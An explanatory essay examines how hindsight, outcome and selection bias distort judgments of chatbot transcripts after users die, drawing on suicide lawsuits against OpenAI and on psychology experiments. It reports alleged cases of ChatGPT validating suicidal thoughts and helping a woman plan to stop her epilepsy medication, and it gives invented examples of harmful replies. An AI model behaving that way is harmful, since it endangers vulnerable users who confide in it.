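# Hindsight and Selection Bias in Judging Chatbot Transcripts After a User's Death

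## Deaths, chat logs and the questions people ask of them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer typed messages and store the conversations. Many people use them for schoolwork or recipes. Others confide in them, including people who are thinking of killing themselves. Some of those users have later died by suicide, leaving behind a chat log, the complete record of their conversations with the chatbot.

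Since 2024, bereaved families in the United States and elsewhere have sued chatbot companies, using chat logs as their main evidence. Nearly everyone who reads these logs already knows that the user died. Most people see only excerpts selected for a court filing, an article or a public statement, and hardly anyone can compare them with the logs of users who wrote similar things and lived. These conditions can distort a reader's judgment of what the chatbot did, though they do not excuse a bad reply. A bad reply also does not prove what led to the death.

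### How a private log becomes public

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father suspected that something was wrong as soon as he watched a video the boy had left, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Lebanese police began to examine the boy's devices, and the family waited three months without news before reaching lawyers in the United States, who sued in October. Announcing the case, Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group that represents the family, said that Mathias had been healthy and that ChatGPT, unprompted, had drawn him into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, quoted his father as saying that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three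 sessions. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023, so the count covers a small part of what he and the chatbot wrote.

Most logs are too long to print in full. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle engineer whose case is discussed below, say in their complaint that her activity on ChatGPT reached 10,761 messages in a single month. Somebody has to choose which messages to show, and in a lawsuit the family's lawyers usually choose first.

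The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, made parts of his chat log public and said that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied that it was to blame. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

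Judges decide how much more of a chat log the public may read. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused OpenAI's request to seal the ChatGPT logs of the person who carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found a blanket seal particularly inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including of passages of tactical advice. The case concerns murder as well as the shooter's own death, but her reasoning also applies to cases about a user's death alone. Publishing excerpts can therefore help make the rest of a log public, which lets readers check whether the excerpts were fair.

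The people who then judge the log know different things. Relatives knew the person and can recognise a joke or a change of tone that a stranger would miss, but they are also grieving. Clinicians know what suicidal people tend to say but have seldom met the user. Journalists work from what a family or a court gives them. Only developers can compare the conversation with those of millions of other users, and they are usually the defendants. Regulators are also involved. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits by eight state attorneys general, whose examples of harm include promoting suicide and failing to discourage it. If a case goes to trial, jurors will read whatever the judge admits. All of these people start out knowing that the user died, which was not in the text the software used to produce each reply.

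### Four questions

Readers of the same log often disagree because they are answering different questions. Four of them need to be kept apart:

1. Was the reply wrong, given what the user had told the chatbot by then?
2. Was the death foreseeable?
3. Did the conversation cause the death?
4. How does the model, the trained program that generates the replies, usually behave?

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A woman writes to a chatbot that she has thought about killing herself for weeks and that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot replies that this is an understandable way to feel and that she knows her family best. She closes the app. Two days later she dies by suicide, and her sister finds a farewell letter dated the week before.

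The reply was wrong. She had stated suicidal thoughts outright and added that she believed she was a burden to others. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists that belief among the verbal signs of suicide risk. A reviewer needs only the message and the reply to reach this verdict, and would reach the same one if she had called a friend the next morning and were alive today.

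Real logs are seldom so easy to judge, partly because people disagree about the standard itself. The Habib family faults ChatGPT for neither ending the conversation nor alerting emergency services when Mathias wrote of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that breaks off a conversation may in effect abandon a user in crisis, which may itself be harmful. They also report that the industry has not agreed on an appropriate response. A reviewer who calls a reply wrong should therefore state the standard used, preferably one fixed before opening the log.

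A reader of her message could have foreseen that she was in danger, but could not have predicted with any confidence that she would die within two days. The primer quotes Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, "only three or four" would die over the next couple of years. At that rate, a prediction that she would die would probably have been wrong, but it would still have been right to treat her message as urgent. Clinicians respond to a risk of this size without needing to know which patient will die, because the harm is grave and a response may help.

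Whether a death is foreseeable can also change over the course of a chat log. The strongest predictors of suicide are past attempts and past self-harm, and most chatbots have no access to that history. People can also move towards a crisis and back out of it within one conversation. In the Habib case, Tech Justice Law stresses that the boy had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If those facts hold up, they help the family on causation by removing rival explanations, but they also make the death harder to foresee, at least until late March 2026. According to the lawsuit, he then began to express suicidal thoughts and asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. Foreseeability needs a separate judgment from that point on, and a reader who judges the whole log at once will miss the change.

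The invented log provides almost no evidence about causation. The letter suggests that the woman had made up her mind before she wrote to the chatbot, which weakens the claim that the reply was a but-for cause, a factor without which the death would not have happened when it did. The claim could still be true, because people who have written such letters do change their minds, and a better reply might have given her a reason to. The log contains only the messages between her and the chatbot, so it doesn't show what happened in the two days after she closed the app.

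One log also cannot show how the model usually behaves. Chatbots generate replies partly by chance, so the same message can get different answers. Suppose the developer submits the woman's message to the same model a thousand times and reviewers find 4 replies as bad as the one she got. The failure rate, the share of comparable conversations in which the model gives a reply that breaks a stated standard, is then 0.4 per cent. If they found 400, it would be 40 per cent. Her log is consistent with either rate. The lower rate would not excuse the reply she got, but it would call for a different remedy than the higher one.

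Bowen Wan's case, which concerns epilepsy and not suicide, is a real example of how the quality of a chatbot's replies and the cause of a death are separate questions. She died in February 2026 after reducing the medication that controlled her seizures. Her parents allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision, then drew up a plan for stopping the drug and later explained away her symptoms. Her specialist told *The New York Times* that withdrawing the treatment would have been inappropriate, which is evidence about the quality of the replies if the parents describe them accurately. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The parents also point to a low level of the drug in her body, which fits their account, but IBTimes UK notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused the death.

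Each side in the litigation tends to answer one question with material about another. Tech Justice Law presents three individual histories to show that OpenAI released a defective product, which is a claim about the model in general. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family combines foreseeability and cause in a single sentence and does not address whether the replies were acceptable. A spokesperson responded to the Wan suit by saying that newer models recognise urgent situations better, which describes the typical behaviour of different models. The attorneys general base their main charge on OpenAI's public assurances of safety. In principle, they could use a high failure rate to show that those assurances were false, even if they could not trace any one death to a conversation.

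### Terms for the errors

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. A reader who knows that the woman died may feel that anyone could have seen it coming that evening.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result instead of by what the person deciding knew at the time. A reader shows this bias if he condemns the chatbot's reply more severely because the user died than he would condemn the same reply to a woman who lived. Hindsight bias instead distorts the reader's estimate of how likely the death was. The two biases often occur together, but either can occur alone.

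*Selection bias* is error that arises because the cases or passages someone examines differ systematically from those left out. It can favour either party, since a family's lawyers have reason to quote the worst reply in a log and a company has reason to quote the replies that urged the user to seek help.

A *base rate* is how common an event is in a whole group. For chatbots, that group is very large. In a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued in the main group of lawsuits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers cite the company's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. In a population of that size, some people will die by suicide every week, and some of them will have used ChatGPT shortly before, whether or not it affected them. The lawyers cite the number to show how many people a dangerous product could reach, which is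 also a legitimate use of it.

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened had one thing been different. Every claim about cause implies one, and the choice matters because the woman might have lived if the chatbot had given a better reply but died if there had been no chatbot, or the reverse.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

Most of the cases against OpenAI over suicide and psychological harm are now coordinated in one California proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One judge manages the lawsuits together, but each plaintiff keeps an individual claim. The petitioners asked the court to coordinate eight cases. OpenAI filed a brief in support, while the Raine family and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed the petition. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted it for twelve cases, including the Raine case. Some of the plaintiffs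 are users who survived and allege psychological injury.

In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. It has four co-lead counsel, one liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These lawyers will strongly influence which parts of which logs the court sees first.

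The attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida brought a similar suit. Bernard and Hendrix count four new private suits filed in San Francisco the same day. Of these, only the Habib suit concerns a suicide. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT brought on psychosis from which they are recovering, and James Gates alleges that it helped his wife plan his murder. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect the new cases to join the coordinated proceeding, which included 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal. Other relatives have also sued, including the mother in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

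A separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and himself, is also going ahead. In April a judge held that a similar suit in state court did not displace it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports. He ruled only on where the claims could proceed and did not decide whether they were true.

The litigation began in October 2024, when two of the law firms now suing OpenAI filed what they call the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company, over Character.AI, an app whose users converse with invented characters. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let much of the claim go forward in 2025. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the two holdings that matter most for later plaintiffs. The court treated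 the chatbot as a product for claims about its design features, and it declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech. In California, OpenAI disputes the first point and calls ChatGPT a service, because stricter liability rules apply to products. The *Garcia* court ruled before trial, when the question is whether the facts a plaintiff alleges would support a claim if they were true. It did not decide whether they were true, and its ruling does not show how the suits against Character.AI fared afterwards.

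A search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no trial date, verdict or settlement in the coordinated California cases, though it may have missed one.

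## How knowing that a user died changes the judgment of a reply

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot over ten days. He has lost his job and is sleeping badly. He asks how to cancel his gym membership and wants help planning a weekend with his brother, whom he hasn't seen for a year. One evening he says he is "done with all this". The chatbot drafts a cancellation letter, suggests trains and gives advice about sleep. A reader who knows that the man died by suicide a week later will probably think he was settling his affairs and going to say goodbye. If he instead found another job in the spring, the same messages look like those of a man saving money and turning to his family.

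A reader who learns that the user died reinterprets the log in stages. The reader first connects the death with everything else in the log. Messages that fit the death now look like warnings, while a joke or a plan for the summer seems less important. By the time the reader asks what the chatbot should have noticed, they see a pattern that nobody could have seen at the time. The reader may then try to disregard the death, but mostly fails. Psychologists have measured each of these stages, though in other settings.

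### Warnings that appear afterwards

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and four ways it might have ended. The experiment used four events, two of them historical and two of them clinical cases of people in therapy. One group learned nothing about the ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as fact, so three of them were told a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been and rated how relevant each detail was to the outcome.

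In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. False endings raised the estimates as true ones did, so the students cannot simply have been picking up clues to what really happened.

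The less likely an ending had seemed beforehand, the more knowing it influenced judgments, measured in odds. This is a concern for readers of chat logs, because suicide is very unlikely to follow any one conversation. However, the result may not extend to events that rare, since even the least likely ending in the experiment started at 6.3 per cent, far above the chance that a given user will die.

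The relevance ratings show how an ordinary detail can look like a warning to someone who knows the outcome. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who knew no ending rated this detail's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

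Doctors do something similar with patients' records. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) ran focus groups in England and Wales about a psychiatric patient whose case came from a real homicide investigation. Halfway through the discussion, each group learned one of three endings: a homicide, a suicide or no harm. Doctors who heard about a homicide put more stress on passages about danger to other people than they had before. Those who heard that no harm had occurred thought much better of the original treatment plan. However, the participants did not change the plans they themselves favoured, and these preliminary results come from only ten people.

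Trying to ignore the ending helps very little. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points on average, which was not reliably less than the 10.8 points in the original experiment. In a further experiment, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who knew it put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. A reader who insists that any competent listener would have spotted the danger is also guessing what someone would have thought without knowing the ending.

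Knowing what happened can also change people's memory of what they expected. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they thought had happened. Relatives and company employees who describe how worried they were before a death may honestly misremember in the same way. An email or text message from the time is better evidence of what they thought.

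Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiment about ignoring the ending have produced mixed results. Researchers usually express the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a successful replication by Chen and colleagues in 2021, with 890 participants and an average *d* of 0.60. In the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and combining all the comparisons gave a *d* of 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed one by Pinto in 2024, but the entry's wording is so close to the Brazilian preprint's that the two may be the same project.

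Hundreds of other papers report evidence of hindsight bias, so one or two failures do not overturn it, but they do make it unwise to apply a fixed number from Fischhoff's students to a courtroom. The Brazilian participants also read about emotionally neutral events, so their answers cannot show how strongly a teenager's death would affect a reader.

### Good decisions that end badly

Fischhoff measured how likely people thought an outcome had been. Knowing the outcome can also change how people rate a decision, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed this by asking 20 students to rate a set of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. Eight per cent of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides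 to go ahead. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05 if he died, although the risk was 8 per cent in both versions.

The students may have thought the doctor knew more than the description said, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have extra information about the outcome. The forty participants still rated the thinking behind a bet as better when it won. They also gave lower ratings to people who had chosen a safe sum of money if the bet they had turned down would have won.

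Baron and Hershey asked eight of the original students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision, and seven said no. Those seven still let outcomes affect their judgments, and so did four students who said they had not taken the outcome into account.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people. Each participant saw only one ending, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. On average, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. This is a large effect (*d* = 1.10), but it comes from a single scenario.

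Unlike the students, most of the online participants thought that people *should* take the outcome into account when they evaluate a decision. Only 44 said that people should not, and they still rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones, at 1.71 against 0.96. Jurors who think it is right to judge a decision by its result have no reason to resist doing so, and telling them to be fair may not change anything.

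### Doctors who review other doctors

Every participant in the online experiment was told of either a success or a failure, so the experiment cannot show whether the failure lowered the rating or the success raised it. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) included a group that was not told the outcome. They sent four written cases to 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners, and designed the cases so that the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor. The table gives the share of doctors who rated the care adequate.

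| Case and designed quality of care | Bad ending | No ending given | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, learning of a bad outcome cut the share of doctors who approved of the care by almost half, while learning of a good outcome hardly changed it. In the chest pain case, few doctors approved when they didn't know the outcome. Learning of a bad outcome made little difference, but learning of a good one tripled the share who approved. If people judge chat logs the same way, they may be too harsh on a mediocre reply when the user died and too lenient on a terrible reply when the user lived.

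The doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. In the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 14.9 per cent among doctors who were not told the outcome and 32.4 per cent among those told it was bad. The headache case was again the exception, with estimates of 6.6 and 8.0 per cent. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare whether or not they were told it had happened. Gupta and colleagues found the same exception in an earlier American study that used these cases, and suggested that excellent care attracts less outcome bias. If so, a clearly excellent chatbot reply might also be judged with less bias. But the evidence is thin, because both studies used the same headache case.

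Real logs contain mistakes more often than excellent replies, and one experiment tested how knowing the outcome affects the judgment of a mistake. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam to mark trainee doctors in six invented cases. Each trainee settled on one diagnosis and failed to consider another. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without checking for a blood clot in the lungs. The patient recovered in one version, and in the other had a clot and got worse.

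Supervisors gave the trainees 6.26 out of 10 on average after a good ending and 5.25 after a bad one, though the mistake was the same in both versions. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the ending could decide whether a trainee passed. The experiment doesn't show which mark was fairer. Perhaps the supervisors were right to fail the trainee who harmed a patient and should also have failed the one whose case ended well.

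Supervisors wrote about 31 per cent more criticism after a bad ending. Yet 97 per cent of all their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so a reader could not have told from them that the ending had influenced the supervisors. An expert's report on a chat log could likewise discuss only the replies and still be severe because the expert knew the user had died.

The seriousness of the harm also affects the judgment. Van Sassen and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Caplan in which reviewers more often called care inadequate when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. Death is more serious still, though no published comparison of this kind covers chat logs.

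### Psychiatrists and a patient's suicide

The experiment that comes closest to judging a chat log was published in 2007 by Herbert LeBourgeois, Paul Appelbaum and colleagues. They recruited 235 American psychiatrists, about a quarter of those invited. Each read a short file about a 34-year-old man who had come to an emergency department with suicidal thoughts. A psychiatrist had assessed him and, instead of admitting him, sent him home with an appointment seven days later. About half of the participants, picked at random, also learned that he had killed himself two days after leaving. The files were otherwise identical, and the researchers reminded everyone to rely only on the hospital chart.

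Participants rated the man's risk at the time of his release on a scale of 1 to 7, where 4 meant moderate risk. Those who knew about the suicide gave an average rating of 4.9, and the others gave 4.2. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was smaller, 4.0 against 3.6, for a second patient, who was released from a hospital and in one version later killed a man.

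The researchers also asked whether the psychiatrist in the file had met the standard of care, the level of skill that the profession expects, which is closer to what a court decides. Of the participants who did not know about the suicide, 59.0 per cent said yes, compared with 49.1 per cent of those who knew. The difference was not statistically significant. According to Psychiatric News' *Hindsight May Compromise Expert-Witness Objectivity*, the researchers called this "a somewhat reassuring result" because it suggested that hindsight may bias verdicts about negligence less than estimates of risk.

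The result is only somewhat reassuring because the experiment was too small to settle the matter. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95 per cent range from a 3-point rise in approval to a 23-point fall, so knowing about the suicide may have had no effect on the verdicts, or it may have turned more than a fifth of the participants against the psychiatrist. Disagreement about the standard mattered at least as much. Of the participants who knew nothing about the suicide, 41 per cent still thought the care fell short.

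The size of the bias depended on who was judging. Roughly half of the participants belonged to the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, whose members often work as expert witnesses. Knowing about the suicide raised their average risk rating only from 4.5 to 4.8, which was not a significant change. The other psychiatrists' average rose from 4.0 to 5.0. Appelbaum told Psychiatric News that familiarity with legal work seems to neutralise the effect. The academy's members also rated the man's risk higher to begin with, which left their ratings less room to rise and may explain part of the difference.

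Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, found a similar split when people rated the chance that an offender would reoffend. Knowing how the case ended affected the ratings of the 52 novices but not those of the 49 professionals. However, the professionals were divided among three conditions, with about 16 in each, and a moderate effect can easily go undetected in groups that small.

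Jurors are more like the novices. LaBine and LaBine asked members of the public to judge how a therapist dealt with a potentially dangerous patient. Those who read that the patient had become violent rated the therapist's actions as less reasonable. In a case about a chatbot, knowing that the user died might therefore sway the jurors but not an experienced expert witness.

### From doctors to chatbots

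These experiments all tested how people judge other people's decisions. There seems to be no published experiment in which participants were randomly told that a user had died or had lived, and then rated the chatbot's replies. Such a test would be cheap to run. Until then, the case for bias in reading chat logs rests on analogy with judgments of human decisions.

Judging a chatbot log after a death is like judging a medical file in the respects that matter most. Both kinds of reader work from a written record, know how it ended and have to decide whether someone missed a danger. Hindsight may affect judgments of a long log even more than judgments of a short medical file. LeBourgeois and colleagues kept their files under 750 words, whereas a heavy user can exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot in a month. Among so many messages, a reader who knows about a death will almost always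 find some that seem to point towards it.

Other differences could weaken or reverse the effect. People may expect less insight from software than from a psychiatrist and forgive it more readily, though they may also be angrier at a company than at a tired doctor. The most disturbing replies in the lawsuits also do not resemble the choices in the experiments. A psychiatrist deciding whether to admit a patient faces a real dilemma, with risks on both sides, but there is no such dilemma about whether a chatbot should tell a suicidal person that death would be a relief. Knowing that the user died can sway a reader most when the right reply was debatable, and much less when the reply broke a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

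### What a death can fairly tell the reader

A careful reader should still take the death into account, because it is often good evidence about the state the user was in. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 users write messages much like those of the man with the gym membership, and that 200 of them (2 per cent) are in acute danger. One in 200 of those in acute danger dies within the week, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest, so users in acute danger are 50 times more likely to die that week.

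On these figures, about one person in acute danger will die, and so will about one person from the much larger group who are not in acute danger. If all a reader knows about one of the 10,000 is that he died, the chance that he was in acute danger when he wrote is therefore about 50 per cent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. Multiplying the starting odds of 2 to 98 by 50 gives 100 to 98, or almost even odds.

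Raising the estimate from 2 to 50 per cent is correct once the man's death is known. But the chatbot had only his messages, and the chance based on those was 2 per cent. A reader shows hindsight bias by judging the reply as if the chatbot should have arrived at 50 per cent. It is also a mistake to assume that a user who died must have been in acute danger all along. By this calculation, there is an even chance that the man's crisis came later.

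A death can also be evidence of facts that the reader cannot see. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence about a decision when the person who made it knew things that the judge does not. Someone who has read only four messages from a log of several thousand is in the judge's position. The user's death makes it more likely that the unseen messages were alarming, so the reader may reasonably suspect that the chatbot had more signs of danger than those four messages show. A reader with the whole log has far less reason to infer anything from the death, because they can read the other messages directly.

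The chatbot company's staff may have seen test results or internal warnings that outsiders have not. A user's death is a good reason for a court to ask for those documents, which are better evidence of what the company knew than the death itself.

People can also learn about future risk from outcomes. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unknown deck, where you learn something about the rest of the deck from each card. If several users die after similar conversations, a developer should raise its estimate of how dangerous such conversations are and change the model. But the developer did not have that estimate before the deaths, so a fair judgment of the earlier replies cannot assume that it did.

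Courts also have reason to consider whether the user died, because they compensate people for harm that occurred. If two children received the same reply and only one died, that child's family can recover damages that the other family cannot. A court can award those damages without holding that one reply was worse.

### How well anyone can predict a suicide

People and computers predict suicides poorly in advance, though hindsight makes a suicide look predictable. Franklin and colleagues, in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017), combined 365 studies from fifty years of research. They found that the known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

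Statistical models that combine many factors do better at ranking people by risk, but they still cannot identify who will die. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 such models in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). In most, at most one in a hundred people classed as high-risk died by suicide during the study. Large and colleagues applied the point to the courtroom in 2012, warning that expert witnesses who look back at a suicide tend to overestimate how high the risk had been.

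These studies have a limitation that favours the families. Most followed people for months or years and used facts such as a diagnosis or a previous attempt. Few tested what a reader could learn from a detailed conversation on the night of the death. In such a conversation, the person may state a plan and a time, which hospital databases seldom record.

So many people write to chatbots about suicide that it is hard to predict which of them will die by it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company then claimed about 800 million weekly users, which would make that roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI used its own detection methods, which outsiders cannot check, and it does not seem to have published a newer figure.

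Nobody has reported how many of these people die, but Litman's two-year rate for people at high risk allows an illustrative estimate. If we take that rate as 3.5 per cent over 104 weeks, about one in 3,000 would die in a given week, or around 400 of the 1.2 million. The true number could be much lower, because many people who write such messages may not be at high risk in Litman's sense. It could also be higher, but even if the risk were ten times as great, about one in 300 would die that week, and a reader who predicted that a particular person would die would still be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

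The calculation describes an average user in this group. Some of the logs families have made public contain many worrying messages, and a user who returns to the subject for months may face a much greater risk than average. A fair reviewer would estimate the danger from everything the user had written before the reply being judged, and nothing after it.

These numbers are relevant to OpenAI's defence that the harm was unforeseeable. They support the claim that nobody could have known which user would die, or when, but not the claim that nobody could have expected suicidal people to confide in ChatGPT. By October 2025, OpenAI itself had counted more than a million such users a week.

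### Would the reply be wrong had the user lived?

A chatbot can fulfil many of its duties without predicting a death. It does not need to know whether a user is the one in 3,000 who will die in order to withhold information about methods from someone who has expressed suicidal intent, refuse to praise suicide, or avoid advising a user to hide suicidal thoughts from family. This restraint has almost no downside for the other 2,999 users and could save the remaining one. The weak record of suicide prediction therefore does not excuse a chatbot that gave such a person information about methods, praised suicide, or advised a user to hide suicidal thoughts from family.

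Other duties depend heavily on the estimate of risk, because acting on them can do harm. The Habib family faults ChatGPT for not alerting emergency services. If a company did this for every user with explicit indicators, it would send about 3,000 alerts for each death that week, at the illustrative rate above. Some alerts would prevent attempts or bring people into treatment, benefits that the count of deaths does not include. Others would send police to the homes of frightened people who were in no immediate danger and might never confide in anyone again. A developer could reasonably reserve alerts for users who state a plan and a time. Whether Mathias Habib's messages met such a threshold depends on what he had written by then, and readers who know that he died are likely to conclude too easily that they did.

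One way to separate these duties is to ask whether the reply would be wrong had the user lived. The reply to the invented woman who thought her family would be better off without her would still be wrong, because the verdict on it did not depend on her death. Most people would see nothing wrong with a chatbot helping a student with an essay after she mentioned that she was exhausted, if she then handed it in and went on holiday. A reader who condemns the same reply after learning that she died is probably reacting to her death.

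Asking how a reply would look if the user had lived has two weaknesses. Fischhoff's students could not undo their knowledge by trying, and a reader who imagines that the user lived still knows that she died. Only a reviewer who has never learned the ending avoids this problem. Imagining a happy ending may also make the reader too generous, just as Dutch doctors approved of poor care when the patient recovered. A reader inclined to excuse a reply should therefore also ask whether it would still seem acceptable had the user died.

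The man who was "done with all this" is a harder case for both questions. Nobody would fault the replies about the cancellation letter or the trains if he had lived, and his death gives no reason to fault them now. But his remark could have meant the job search or his life, and a friend would probably have asked which. A chatbot can ask too, though the question would be slightly awkward for the many users who mean the job search. On that view, the chatbot should have asked him, and not asking was a modest fault whether or not he died.

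## How parties and reporters choose excerpts

Adam Raine used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death on 11 April 2025. Very few people have read his whole chat log. Everyone else knows it through passages and totals that came from his family's lawyers, from OpenAI's lawyers, or from journalists who relied on one side or the other. Unlike a passage, a total can cover the entire log, but the best-known totals in this case count different things.

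### Four totals from one log

Adam Raine's parents filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* in August 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, reprints in full its paragraph of figures from the chats. According to the family's lawyers, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. In November, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (Insurance Journal, 2025). In December, The Washington Post reported 74 suicide warnings that pointed him to a hotline, based on an analysis of his account that the family's lawyers had shared with the newspaper.

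| Total | Who supplied it | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,275 | The family's lawyers | Times ChatGPT mentioned suicide | Whether ChatGPT was discouraging suicide or helping with it |
| 377 | The family's lawyers, using scores from OpenAI's software | Messages flagged for self-harm content | How ChatGPT replied |
| More than 100 | OpenAI | Times ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people | What else those replies contained |
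| 74 | The family's lawyers, through The Washington Post | Hotline warnings | Suggestions to talk to a relative or friend |

All four totals could be correct. The full name of the American hotline is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so a reply that gives the full name could count toward both the 1,275 and the 74. OpenAI's total is also broader than the newspaper's. If ChatGPT suggested a relative or friend 27 times without mentioning the hotline, that would explain the difference between 74 warnings and 101 directions to seek help. Neither side seems to have published the list of replies it counted.

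The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But ChatGPT also wrote much more than he did, at least in the public exchanges. PolitiFact quotes 32 words of a message Adam wrote about his brother, and ChatGPT's reply to that message was 384 words long. If its replies were usually that long, ChatGPT could have mentioned suicide six times as many times as Adam and still used the word less often per page.

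Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 had confidence scores above 50 per cent, including 23 above 90 per cent. The other 196 scored 50 per cent or lower, and some of those may have been harmless. The software also missed signs of danger, giving a risk score of zero to a photograph from Adam's last night that plainly showed preparations for suicide. The lawyers write that OpenAI's systems recorded the scores in real time. However, outside developers can use the same detection tool, so anyone with a saved log could produce such scores afterwards. Later scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI had on record while Adam was alive.

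To find out how often ChatGPT responded well, a reviewer would have to go through Adam's messages in order, mark those that called for help and check the reply to each one. Dividing the 74 warnings by the 377 flagged messages gives about a fifth, but this is not a reliable measure of how often ChatGPT offered the hotline. Nobody has shown that the warnings followed the flagged messages, and ChatGPT may have written some of the flagged messages itself.

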